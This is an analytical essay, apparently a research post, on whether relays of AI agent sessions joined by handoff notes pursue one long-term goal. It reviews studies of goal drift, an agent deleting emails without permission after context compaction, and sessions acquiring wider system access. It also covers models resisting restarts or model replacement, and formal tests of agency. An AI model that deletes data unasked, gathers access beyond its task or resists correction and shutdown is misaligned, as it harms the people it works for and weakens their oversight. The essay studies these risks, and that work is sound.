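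A mistake can also raise the risk of further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. When the researchers planted more errors in the earlier answers, the models made more errors of their own at the hundredth turn. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. In a relay of models that don't reason first, muddled notes from session 22 might make muddled notes more likely in session 23.

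Other evidence suggests that drift can be repaired. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the predictions of three open models departed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for keeping to the user's goal. The gap leveled off, and restating the goal generally reduced it. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated plateau fell from 20.4 to 17.6. The conversations were short, so the results don't show what would happen over fifty hours, but they resemble the middle row of the table more than the top one.

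An agent can reread an instruction and still not follow it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still did so in 13. In one session, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam. If the accounting notes similarly misdescribe the project, the 98% may be too high even though every session has the original specification.

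The calculation also assumes that sessions make independent mistakes, but copies of one model may make the same ones. Suppose the specification asks for "year-end statements", the company's financial year ends in June, and the model assumes December. All fifty sessions may then reread the sentence and misunderstand it in the same way. In the extreme case, the 98% is the chance that the whole project has the right goal. In the other 2% of cases, every session has the same wrong goal, so the relay still has one goal.

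### Goals in pieces

The calculation leaves out the case where a session has only part of a goal. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) treats an agent's identity as a set of parts, such as a name, a role, a goal and constraints. A part is active at a given step if it is present in a form that can influence what the model does next. For example, a rule stored in a file is inactive until the model reads the file into its context window.

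They distinguish two ways in which an identity with parts *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ can be present during a window, meaning a run of consecutive steps:

- **Occurrence:** for each part *g*ᵢ, there is at least one step in the window at which *g*ᵢ is active.
- **Co-instantiation:** there is at least one step in the window at which all of *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ are active.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but occurrence doesn't imply co-instantiation. Suppose the accounting company keeps its instructions in three files, and the harness tries to save space by loading only the one that seems most relevant to the next item. If each session counts as a step, three sessions might look like this:

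| Session | Goal: move all customer data to the new system | Role: write code, and leave decisions about data to staff | Constraint: never delete a customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Active | – | – |
| 21 | – | Active | – |
| 22 | – | – | Active |

The goal, the role and the constraint each appear in some session, but no session has all three. Session 20 might delete some badly formatted customer records to complete the move, because it has the goal without the constraint against deletion. An auditor who asked about the three separately could easily miss the problem, because the harness might load the right file for each question and the relay would then answer every one correctly.

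Perrier and Bennett turn the distinction into two scores. Weak persistence is the fraction of windows in which occurrence holds, and strong persistence is the fraction in which co-instantiation holds. Written out for a set *T* of windows, they are

*P*<sub>weak</sub> = (number of windows in *T* with occurrence) / |*T*|

*P*<sub>strong</sub> = (number of windows in *T* with co-instantiation) / |*T*|

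The strong persistence score can never exceed the weak one. If the harness keeps rotating the three files, every window of three sessions includes all three (occurrence), but no single session has them all at once (co-instantiation). The relay therefore scores 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong.

Even strong persistence can be too lenient. If every third session loaded all three files and the others loaded only one, every three-session window would include a complete session. The relay would score 1 on both measures, although two out of three sessions would act without the full instructions. For a risky decision, such as deleting records, all the parts have to be active when the decision is made. A one-step window tests this, and the two scores are then equal.

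In the original account, each step is a single model call, tool call or memory update, which is much shorter than a session. The parts of a goal can therefore become separated within session 17 as well as between sessions. For example, the instance might read the constraint in its second minute, and compaction might remove it in the fortieth.

Perrier and Bennett prove that an agent can have high weak persistence and still fail every task that requires its constraints to apply together. They construct an agent with one constraint active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered ones. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but they leave measuring how often deployed systems behave this way to future work. The experiments on summaries show that real agents can lose a rule while keeping the task, but those experiments didn't include persistence scores.

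A goal with several parts is less likely to survive repeated handoffs intact. If each of three parts independently has a 0.98 probability of surviving a handoff and errors are never repaired, the chance that session 50 has all three is about 5%. If every session rereads all three, the chance is 94%. The harness can help by keeping the parts together. When Wang and colleagues extracted users' constraints separately and attached them to each summary, over 90% of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary summaries they tested.

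### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for it by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. The agent also received news stories and investor emails in favor of the other goal, but no orders to switch. The main drift score compares an agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

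All four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters when their instructions simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions said this was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative completely.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, including some with a first phase of 64 quarters, or about 90,000 tokens. But with the longest first phase and added pressure, it failed to sell many of the stocks it had bought for profit, and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction.

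Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents drifted because they copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. Context length alone didn't explain the drift, since most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with one token repeated thousands of times.

One test of goal drift closely resembles a handoff. After the first phase, the researchers cleared the agent's context but kept its original instructions and its portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. The test applied no outside pressure, but it suggests that a handoff can protect a goal as well as lose it, because a new instance given the original specification and the current code might return to the goal more easily than one with its full history still in context.

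A handoff that passes on the full history can have the opposite effect. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave these models the full history of GPT-4o mini after it had drifted and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

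After a longer test in which the goal switched partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Other models often invested new money correctly but kept the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought for the earlier goal. An accounting session might similarly write good new code but leave in place a module that an earlier session had built for the wrong purpose.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had instructions to treat insured patients first but faced pressure to prioritize by medical need. Most models recovered from inherited drift there. The researchers think the simpler decisions may have helped, though the models' own values could also have affected the result.

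In another of their experiments, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to minimizing emissions while leaving its history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A company using either of those two models could edit its specification at noon and not be sure that work at one o'clock followed the new version, if the full transcript was still in context.

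A page of notes falls between these two kinds of handoff. It leaves out most of the earlier actions that a model might copy, but it can pass on a changed description of the goal, as the summary in the inbox experiment did. A note that refunds fail across two tax years seems less likely to change the goal than a note about what the company "really" wants.

Suppose the accounting relay drifts. Its first twenty sessions aim for accurate books. A note about an impatient manager then leads the next fifteen to aim for fast reports, and the last fifteen aim only to pass the remaining tests. Each session is goal-directed for its hour and works around obstacles, but no single outcome explains the choices of all fifty. Sessions 21 to 35 may undo careful checks that sessions 1 to 20 added.

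Goal drift across handoffs would count against the claim that the instances share a long-horizon goal. Each instance would still pursue some goal, but the chain as a whole would not pursue one outcome, so an observer could no longer predict session 50 by asking what would best serve the goal of session 1. The relay could still be one agent, because a person who changes careers is still one person, and a single long run can drift too.

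## Which unit has reasons to preserve itself and gather resources

If the accounting project's goal survives all 49 handoffs, the convergent incentives to preserve itself and gather resources should survive too, because a project with many hours of work left goes better with more access and fewer interruptions. These incentives belong to the current session, the chain or the company, depending on whose gains and losses are counted.

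### An investment of thirty minutes

Suppose each session loses two minutes fetching bank records through a slow export tool. Any session can spend 30 minutes getting wider access to the company's systems and leave the login in the notes, so that no later session has to use the tool. If session *n* does this, the project gains

2(50 − *n*) − 30 minutes.

An instance that cares only about its own item declines, because it would lose half its hour and all the savings would go to later sessions. An instance that cares about the finished project accepts while more than 15 sessions remain. At session 5, the later sessions save a total of 90 minutes, so the project gains an hour. At session 34 the project gains two minutes, and at session 35 it breaks even.

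The instance in session 5 can reach this conclusion without wanting to survive, even though it will never benefit from the login. The chain as a whole now has an incentive to gather resources, although none of its instances wants to keep existing.

Imperfect handoffs weaken the incentive. Let *q* be the probability that a handoff passes on the login, and suppose that once it is lost, nobody finds it again. The expected saving is then

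2(*q* + *q*<sup>2</sup> + … + *q*<sup>50−*n*</sup>) minutes.

If *q* is 0.98, the investment is worth making only up to session 31. If *q* is 0.9, the saving stays below 18 minutes however many sessions remain, so even session 1 should not invest. An always-on agent has no last run, but the investment is still worth making only if *q* is above 15/16. Reliable notes make a relay better at its job and also give it more reason to gather resources.

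The company would like to save the hour too, but it also cares about more than the software. Suppose the extra login adds a 1% chance of a data leak that would take staff 200 hours to clean up. The expected loss is two hours of staff time, so the company should refuse the login even at session 5. A session whose only goal is the finished software ignores that loss, because the leak wouldn't delay the software.

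Counting more projects can reverse the answer. At session 45, access would save the accounting project only ten minutes. If a payroll relay of 50 sessions could use the same login and also save two minutes per session, the total saving would be 110 minutes. A session that sought access this late would be acting as if payroll mattered too, which would suggest an aim broader than the accounting chain's.

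Minsky's chess machine had no reason to stop gathering resources because doing so had no downside for it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom points out that even an agent with a very modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring equipment to check that it had made 32. Similarly, a relay whose fifty tests all pass could find reasons to keep checking the books, unless the harness stopped it.

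### What a relay would protect

Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future has reason to preserve itself, because it can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists. But in a relay, the harness will start session 18 with the same model and specification whatever happens to session 17. Session 17's survival therefore helps achieve the goal only by preserving whatever would be lost in the handoff to session 18.

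Suppose session 18 needs five minutes to read the notes and another five to rediscover something that session 17 knew but didn't write down. Letting session 17 run for a second hour would save the project ten minutes. Getting the login at that point would save later sessions 66 minutes, and losing the notes might set the project back a whole day. An instance that cares about the finished software therefore has a much stronger reason to protect the project's notes, access and continuation than to prolong its own run. Better notes widen this difference, because the next session has less to rediscover and losing the notes would do more damage.

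Bostrom similarly considers keeping one's final goals even more basic than survival for software in general, because a program can move to another machine or make an exact copy of itself. He suggests that, for some purposes, it may be better to tell such agents apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. Fifty sessions with the same final goal would then be one thread even if the notes between them were poor, and a change of goal would end the thread even if the same model kept working. Chalmers's threads instead depend on what memory passes along.

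By Bostrom's argument, a session could have a reason to resist changes to its specification, depending on its final goal. Suppose the company decides to do without year-end statements and edits the specification accordingly. The edit threatens the session's goal if that goal is to produce accurate year-end statements, but not if it is to carry out whatever the current specification says. The argument covers only final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals whenever it learns something new.

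### Why session 5 might care about session 40

So far we have assumed that an instance counts the time of later sessions. One explanation is that each instance wants the finished software. Session 5 then works out that the access is worth having, and session 6 would have concluded the same in its place. On this explanation, the relay is a series of agents that agree. Game theory lets us redescribe them as one forgetful player, but each instance's own reason is enough to explain the decision.

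The engineer could also use the harness to tell the instances to "spend time on anything that will speed up the rest of the project". The instance in session 5 may then seek access just because it is following instructions. In that case the long-term goal is the engineer's, and deleting the instruction should remove the behavior. The instances agree only because they have the same orders, so the instruction doesn't make the chain an agent in its own right. The difference from the previous case can be small, however, since an instance that takes the instruction seriously has the long-term goal while it runs.

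Training or selection could also produce the behavior. If developers reward whole chains for good results, the model could learn to do early work that helps later. An instance might then get the login out of habit, with no thought of session 40. To explain why it has the habit, we would have to mention the habit's effect on the chain, which is not among the instance's own aims.

This gives the best case for calling the chain one agent, but only if the habit responds to circumstances. If sessions seek access at session 48 as readily as at session 5, the behavior resembles one of Drexler's tropisms more than a choice. If they stop when too few sessions remain, and find another route when one is blocked, then the chain's result explains much of what they do. Even then, training may have given each instance the long-term goal, which would again make the chain a series of agents that agree. We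 can't determine which has happened from the training reward alone.

### Rewarding the whole chain

Shah's argument that bounded services wouldn't optimize over the long term assumed that training rewards each service only for results within its own episode. Some current methods for training long-running agents also reward results beyond the episode.

*ReSum* (2025) trains web-search agents that rely on compaction. Each summary divides the run into segments, much as handoffs divide a relay into sessions. The method looks only at the final answer, which earns a reward *R* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares several attempts at the same question. In the usual form of this calculation, an attempt's score is

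*A* = (*R* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every segment of an attempt receives the same score, even a first segment that ended long before the answer. In the accounting example, this would be like rewarding session 5 for how the whole project turned out, so training would favor the aggregate view that Shah wanted to avoid.

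The method still wouldn't necessarily teach a model to get the login. When the reward depends only on a correct answer, saving two minutes raises it only if the relay might otherwise run out of time. The reward also ends with the task, so it doesn't directly reinforce keeping the login for the payroll project.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe similar training for Composer, a coding model made by Cursor. Composer's own summaries are part of its training, so the developers can train it on sequences of work much longer than its context window. It learns to do coding tasks that take hundreds of actions.

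Developers don't have to reward every segment. *Traverse* (2026) describes a web search method that trains only on the last one. The reasoning is that a run may succeed only because its last summary dropped misleading evidence, so rewarding earlier segments would also reward the mistakes that produced that evidence. A failed run may likewise have gathered useful evidence early and gone wrong at the end. The last segment has no successors, so training on it can't reward an agent for preparing for later work. But the same model runs every segment, so what it learns from the last one can still affect its behavior in the others.

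### Selection without instructions

Selection can also favor learners that help later stages, even when each learner is rewarded only for the present. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its past self. Defecting brings a higher reward now, while cooperating helps the agent in the next round. The agents were set up to value only the current reward, so they should have defected.

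Some ordinary learning algorithms learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each comparison covers many rounds, so it can favor learners that help their own future selves. With this training, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes learned to cooperate even without population-based training.

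A company could set up the same kind of selection by accident. Suppose it runs ten accounting relays for ten branches, each with slightly different instructions, and every month it gives the two slowest relays the instructions of the two fastest. A relay that gets wider access at session 5 finishes an hour sooner. Instructions that happen to encourage gaining access will spread, even if the company never decided to reward it.

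Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested in one copy would have left before the investment paid off. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. The method also depends on the learners being different. If developers train a single model for all ten branches, moving it between branches changes little, because the session that invests and the session that benefits run the same model.

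Notes can undergo selection too. A line such as "copy this warning into every future version of these notes" is more likely to reach session 50 than an equally useful line without that instruction. The line has no reasons to preserve itself, but a reviewer who sees it survive dozens of handoffs might wrongly conclude that the relay was protecting it for some purpose.

### Six answers to what an AI is

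What an instance tries to preserve may also depend on what it takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit et al., 2026) describes six boundaries an AI could draw around itself: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its character, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, the line of successive models, and all the copies running at once. Researchers have sometimes provoked hostile behavior by telling a model that a newer one will replace its weights. A model that identifies with its weights might treat this as death, while one that identifies with the line of successive models might see it as growing older.

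They later gave examples of self-preservation for four of the boundaries. The table adds what *The Artificial Self* suggests for the line of models and the collective, and applies all six to the accounting relay.

| What the AI identifies with | How it might preserve itself | What a session might do in the accounting relay |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation | Keep the user engaged for longer | Try to get a second hour |
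| The weights | Prevent the model's retirement | Oppose a switch to another company's model |
| The model with its tools and memory | Get more tools, or use a smarter model | Seek the wider access, and perhaps welcome a better model |
| The character | Get into the training data of later models | Leave text that might help train a later model in the same character |
| The line of models | Accept retirement in favor of a successor | Support an upgrade to the next version |
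| All running copies | Sacrifice single copies for the whole | Stop early if another project needs the computing power more |

Of the six, the model with its tools and memory is the closest match to a relay, though none matches exactly. Copies that run at the same time may have nothing to do with accounting, and one conversation covers only one session. The example of self-preservation given for the model with its tools and memory is also the closest to the access calculation. A system that identified with this combination might be quite willing to replace its model, whereas a system that identified with its weights would have reason to resist that.

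The researchers also tested which identities models prefer. In one experiment, they gave each of 15 models an identity in the system prompt, then asked it to rate switching to several others from −2 to +2. Identities based on the weights or the character averaged almost +0.6. A self-contradictory version of the weights identity averaged −1.72.

A second experiment compared the six boundaries in 13 models. Models given any of the six in a prompt chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials. Models told only that they were AI assistants usually wanted to switch, and 11 of the 13 liked the character identity best. Unusually, GPT-5.2 disliked identities that last beyond a conversation, and it never chose to stay with the collective identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the identity made up of the model with its tools and memory 4.3 out of 5. The same harness might therefore encourage different self-images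 in different models.

A model that rates a switch poorly won't necessarily try to prevent it. More important for relays, Douglas and colleagues found that changing the boundary could change a model's behavior as much as changing its goal. They set the boundaries through system prompts and measured the effect on a task designed to reveal misaligned behavior. If this holds for relays, two harnesses with the same specification could produce different behavior because one prompt includes "you are session 5, responsible for item 5" and the other includes "you are the agent building the company's accounting system". The second wording may lead the instance to count the later sessions' time as its own.

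### Suggestion or standing incentive

A skeptic could reply that these experiments show only how suggestible models are. If a model starts protecting its model family after a prompt tells it to identify with that family, and stops when someone deletes the prompt, it may just be playing a part. Dung and Thormann (2026) examine the more general view that language models only play the roles of agents and don't act intentionally, and ask what evidence could distinguish role play from genuine agency. On this view, a model that describes its stage fright may be behaving like a certain kind of person without having any fear.

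The identity in a model's prompt strongly affects which identities it prefers, but some of its preferences come from training. In the second experiment, the identity already in the prompt explained 15% to 55% of the variation in a model's ratings, and the appeal of the identity on offer explained 22% to 55%.

The objection is also less reassuring for a relay than for a single chat, because the harness repeats the prompt every hour. An instance that is only playing a long-term project manager can still get the login, and its successor will receive the same role. But if the incentive exists only in the prompt, rewriting the prompt should remove it.

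An identity learned in training would be harder to remove. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. For each identity, they used 1,200 short questions and answers that explained what "I" referred to and when it would end. They removed anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. The later test prompts didn't tell the models what to identify with.

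In one test, which closely resembles a handoff, a proposed restart would end the model's current process, and a new process with the same parameters would take over its work. The versions trained to identify with their running process refused the restart in 62% of their decisions on average, compared with averages of 3% to 11% for the other four identities. The versions trained to identify with their goal were among the most willing to accept it.

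In another test, the proposal was to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to an identical deployment elsewhere. The goal versions approved 95% of the time and the process versions 11%. When the replacement was an unrelated model with a different objective, the goal versions approved 52% of the time. This roughly fits Bostrom's argument. A model that identifies with its goal readily gives up its own run if the goal will still be pursued, but is more reluctant if it won't be.

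Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would approve a complete copy of themselves that didn't help with the task. Untrained models approved 15% of the time on average. The process versions approved 24% of the time, and versions with the other four identities averaged between 42% and 53%. The effect varied between models, though, and Gemma's approval fell from 69% before training to 12% or less afterwards, whichever identity it learned.

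These results answer only part of the objection. They show that an identity can affect a model's choices without being in the prompt, but each test was a single question about an imaginary situation, and the models had no tools they could use to resist anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, and some of their comparisons with untrained models are inconsistent. They report that training models to identify with their preferences made them 24 percentage points more likely to reject a change of preferences, but in their detailed figures every untrained model already rejected such a change at least 92% of the time. Comparisons between the trained versions don't have this problem.

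Another identity in the study is closer to a relay because it includes the tools, access and memory through which a model acts. The researchers asked models to choose which three of six things a second deployment should take over from the first, when approved replacements for the rest would work equally well. Models trained on this identity included their tool connections and access settings 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the other trained versions. The untrained models did so 81% of the time, so a model can favor keeping its access without being trained to treat that access as part of itself.

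## How to test for a goal at the level of the chain

If session 5 of the accounting project gets a login that only later sessions will use, it may be working toward the finished software or following a habit from training. To investigate, we can look at how the model's choices change when circumstances change, and whether one goal predicts all fifty sessions better than fifty separate goals do. Asking the model won't settle the question, because it can describe a goal that has no effect on what it does. Researchers have developed three formal ways to run such tests, but they tried them on single systems and small artificial worlds, so the methods need some adaptation for a relay.

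### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

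The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (*D*), but the floor is icy, so its final position (*X*) matches its choice only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse gets a utility (*U*) of 1 if it finds the cheese. An ordinary causal graph has two arrows, *D* → *X* → *U*. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each of the three, which sets how that part of the world works. These mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. Arrows can run between them too. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse's decision rule changes, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule.

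The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Mark an arrow between two mechanisms as terminal if it passes two checks. The decision rule must still respond to the other variable's mechanism when that variable no longer affects anything else. It must stop responding when the decision itself no longer affects anything.
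3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves it.
4. Give the same color to all decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect. Each color is one agent.

The cheese passes both checks, but the ice fails, because the mouse would stop caring how slippery the floor was if its position had no effect on its chance of finding cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can respond to each change.

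In the accounting project, the decision could be whether session 5 tries to get the login. The experimenter replaces the slow export tool with a fast one and tells the session. If it no longer seeks the login, its choice depended on what access would do for later work. The experimenter can then restore the slow tool but say that the project will finish on the same date, with the same result, however much time the sessions save. If the session again doesn't seek the login, saving time was only a means to something else.

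The answer depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph omits a utility, the procedure labels whatever directly causes it as a utility instead. An engineer who records whether tests pass but not whether the books are accurate would therefore conclude that the relay's goal is passing tests, even if its goal is accurate books.

The result also depends on whether training counts as part of the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. An instance of a language model can adapt more directly, by reading about the change. But if session 5 kept seeking a login after reading that it was useless, and stopped only after developers retrained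 the model, the adaptation would come from training.

### Agents that share a utility

The coloring step can treat agents that share a goal as one agent, which is a problem for testing relays. Kenton and colleagues tried it on a game in which a human and a robot share one utility but only the human knows what the human prefers, and the procedure assigned every decision to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake and suggest that a future version could separate the human from the robot by what each can recall. The current procedure could distinguish fifty sessions that each want their own item done from fifty that all want good software, but it could not distinguish the fifty that agree from a single agent.

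Parts that lack a goal can also form a system that has one. In an actor-critic learning program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor aims for a high rating and the critic aims for accuracy, so neither pursues the reward itself, but the program as a whole does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves that a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent is faithful to the detailed one, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of interventions on the parts. The paper counts a group as a collective agent when a model of this kind successfully predicts the group's behavior.

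A relay could work the same way. Suppose an AI reviewer rates every session's work by predicting how good the finished software will be, and the sessions want only high ratings. The relay would then steer toward good software even though neither the sessions nor the reviewer wants it.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent, except in a trivial sense, if none of the parts would change its own policy in response to anything. The proof assumes, among other things, that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. If the calls that solved the million-move puzzle would have followed the same rule whatever the result was worth, this theorem would rule out the chain being an agent.

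Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this cut the error by 95.0% under a voting system designed to reward honest voting, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9.3% larger. How well a country could be predicted as one agent therefore depended on how its citizens' votes were combined. In a relay, the handoff does the combining, so whether the same fifty sessions are predictable as one agent might depend on how good their notes are.

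### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask which of two explanations makes a system's behavior more probable. A device follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. Let *A* be the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, averaged over many possible goals, and let *B* be its probability if the system is a device, averaged over many possible rules. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

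P(agent | behavior) = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

In the most general version, a rule or goal that takes *ℓ* bits to describe starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so more complicated explanations start with less weight.

The test used a triangle that moved around a grid with four colored balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation led by 6.85 nats. A nat is a logarithmic unit of evidence. Each nat of lead makes the behavior about 2.7 times as probable under the leading explanation, so a lead of 6.85 makes it more than 900 times as probable. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation led by about 19 nats.

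A device explanation of the accounting relay might be the rule "take the next unfinished item, run its tests, try three fixes, write notes". If that rule predicted what the sessions did as well as any goal did, we would not need to mention a goal.

One of the grid experiments resembles goal drift. The triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. A model of the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal fit this path poorly, with a loss of 92.1 nats against 64.5 for a model of it as a device (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the modeled agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the loss fell to 30.3.

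The relay described earlier aimed first for accurate books, then for fast reports, and finally just to pass the tests. With four possible aims and one scored choice per session, the switching rule would subtract about 14 nats for that history and about 4 for a relay that never changed its aim. A relay can therefore switch aims once or twice and still look like an agent, but each further switch weakens that explanation.

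Kenton and colleagues object that this method relies only on what a system actually does. It may therefore classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. A relay that reached a good result by luck would raise the same problem, which is a reason to intervene in a chain as well as observe it.

### How well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score where Kenton and colleagues give a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a particular utility function *u*. We first need to know what that assumption predicts. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, this policy chooses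 option *d* in situation *s* with probability

*m*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* E[*u* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(*β* E[*u* | *d*′, *s*]).

E[*u* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the option, and *β* represents skill. At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The score of a system with policy *π* is then

MEG<sub>*u*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*m*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log *m*(*D* | *s*<sub>*D*</sub>) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>) ) ].

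The sum covers all decisions *D*. For each decision, *s*<sub>*D*</sub> is what the system can observe and *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options. The last term subtracts what pure guessing would achieve, and taking the maximum selects the level of skill that predicts best. A mouse that can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. One that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the most a single two-way choice allows.

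MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This avoids the problem Drexler raised about the scale of utilities, at least when measuring one goal at a time. The score is zero for random choices and for any goal the system can't affect. The maximum score is the sum of log *n*<sub>*D*</sub> over all decisions, or 34.7 nats for fifty two-way choices. A system that reliably avoids an outcome can score as high as one that reliably brings it about.

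Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because more policies would succeed with three. If almost any code could pass the tests for the accounting software, we would learn little from a perfect record about what the sessions were aiming at.

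Another theorem applies directly to handoffs. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness toward the intermediate state as toward the distant outcome, provided we allow every possible utility function over each. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent directed at next week must also appear directed at tomorrow. Session 17 can affect the finished software only through the code and notes it leaves behind, so its choices will fit the goal of leaving a certain kind of handoff at least as well as the goal of finishing the software. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter has to change what a good handoff leads to.

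### Scoring fifty choices

Here is a simplified version of the calculation for a whole chain, scored on the choices the sessions actually made. Each of the fifty sessions makes one choice between two options, such as whether to repair a fault outside its own item. One hypothesis holds that all the sessions are pursuing the finished software, and it gives each choice made a probability of 0.9. A rival hypothesis holds that each session wants only its own item done, and it gives each choice made a probability of 0.6. Their gains over guessing are

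50 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 29.4 nats and 50 × ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 9.1 nats.

The difference of about 20 nats means that the choices are some 640 million times as probable under the chain-level hypothesis.

In this example, each hypothesis favors the option that the session took every time, which inflates both scores. If the chain-level hypothesis assigned a probability of 0.9 to its favored option and was right in 45 of the 50 cases, it would gain 18.4 nats. If the session-level hypothesis assigned 0.6 to its favored option and was right in 30 cases, it would gain only 1.0 nats. MEG uses averages of this kind.

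After the project has finished, we could fit the choices better than either hypothesis does by inventing a goal for each session that favors exactly what it did. We might say, for example, that session 17 wanted to repair the fault and session 18 wanted to leave it alone. Each choice would then have a probability of 1, for a gain of 34.7 nats. But there are 2<sup>50</sup> such hypotheses, one for each possible set of choices, and we found this one only by looking at what the sessions did. A fair comparison subtracts the logarithm of that number from the gain.

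| Hypothesis, chosen after the fact | Gain over guessing | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal for the chain, out of 1,000 candidates | 29.4 | 6.9 | 22.5 |
| One rule that gives each session its own goal, out of 1,000 candidates | 9.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Fifty separate goals, each fitted to one choice | 34.7 | 34.7 | 0 |

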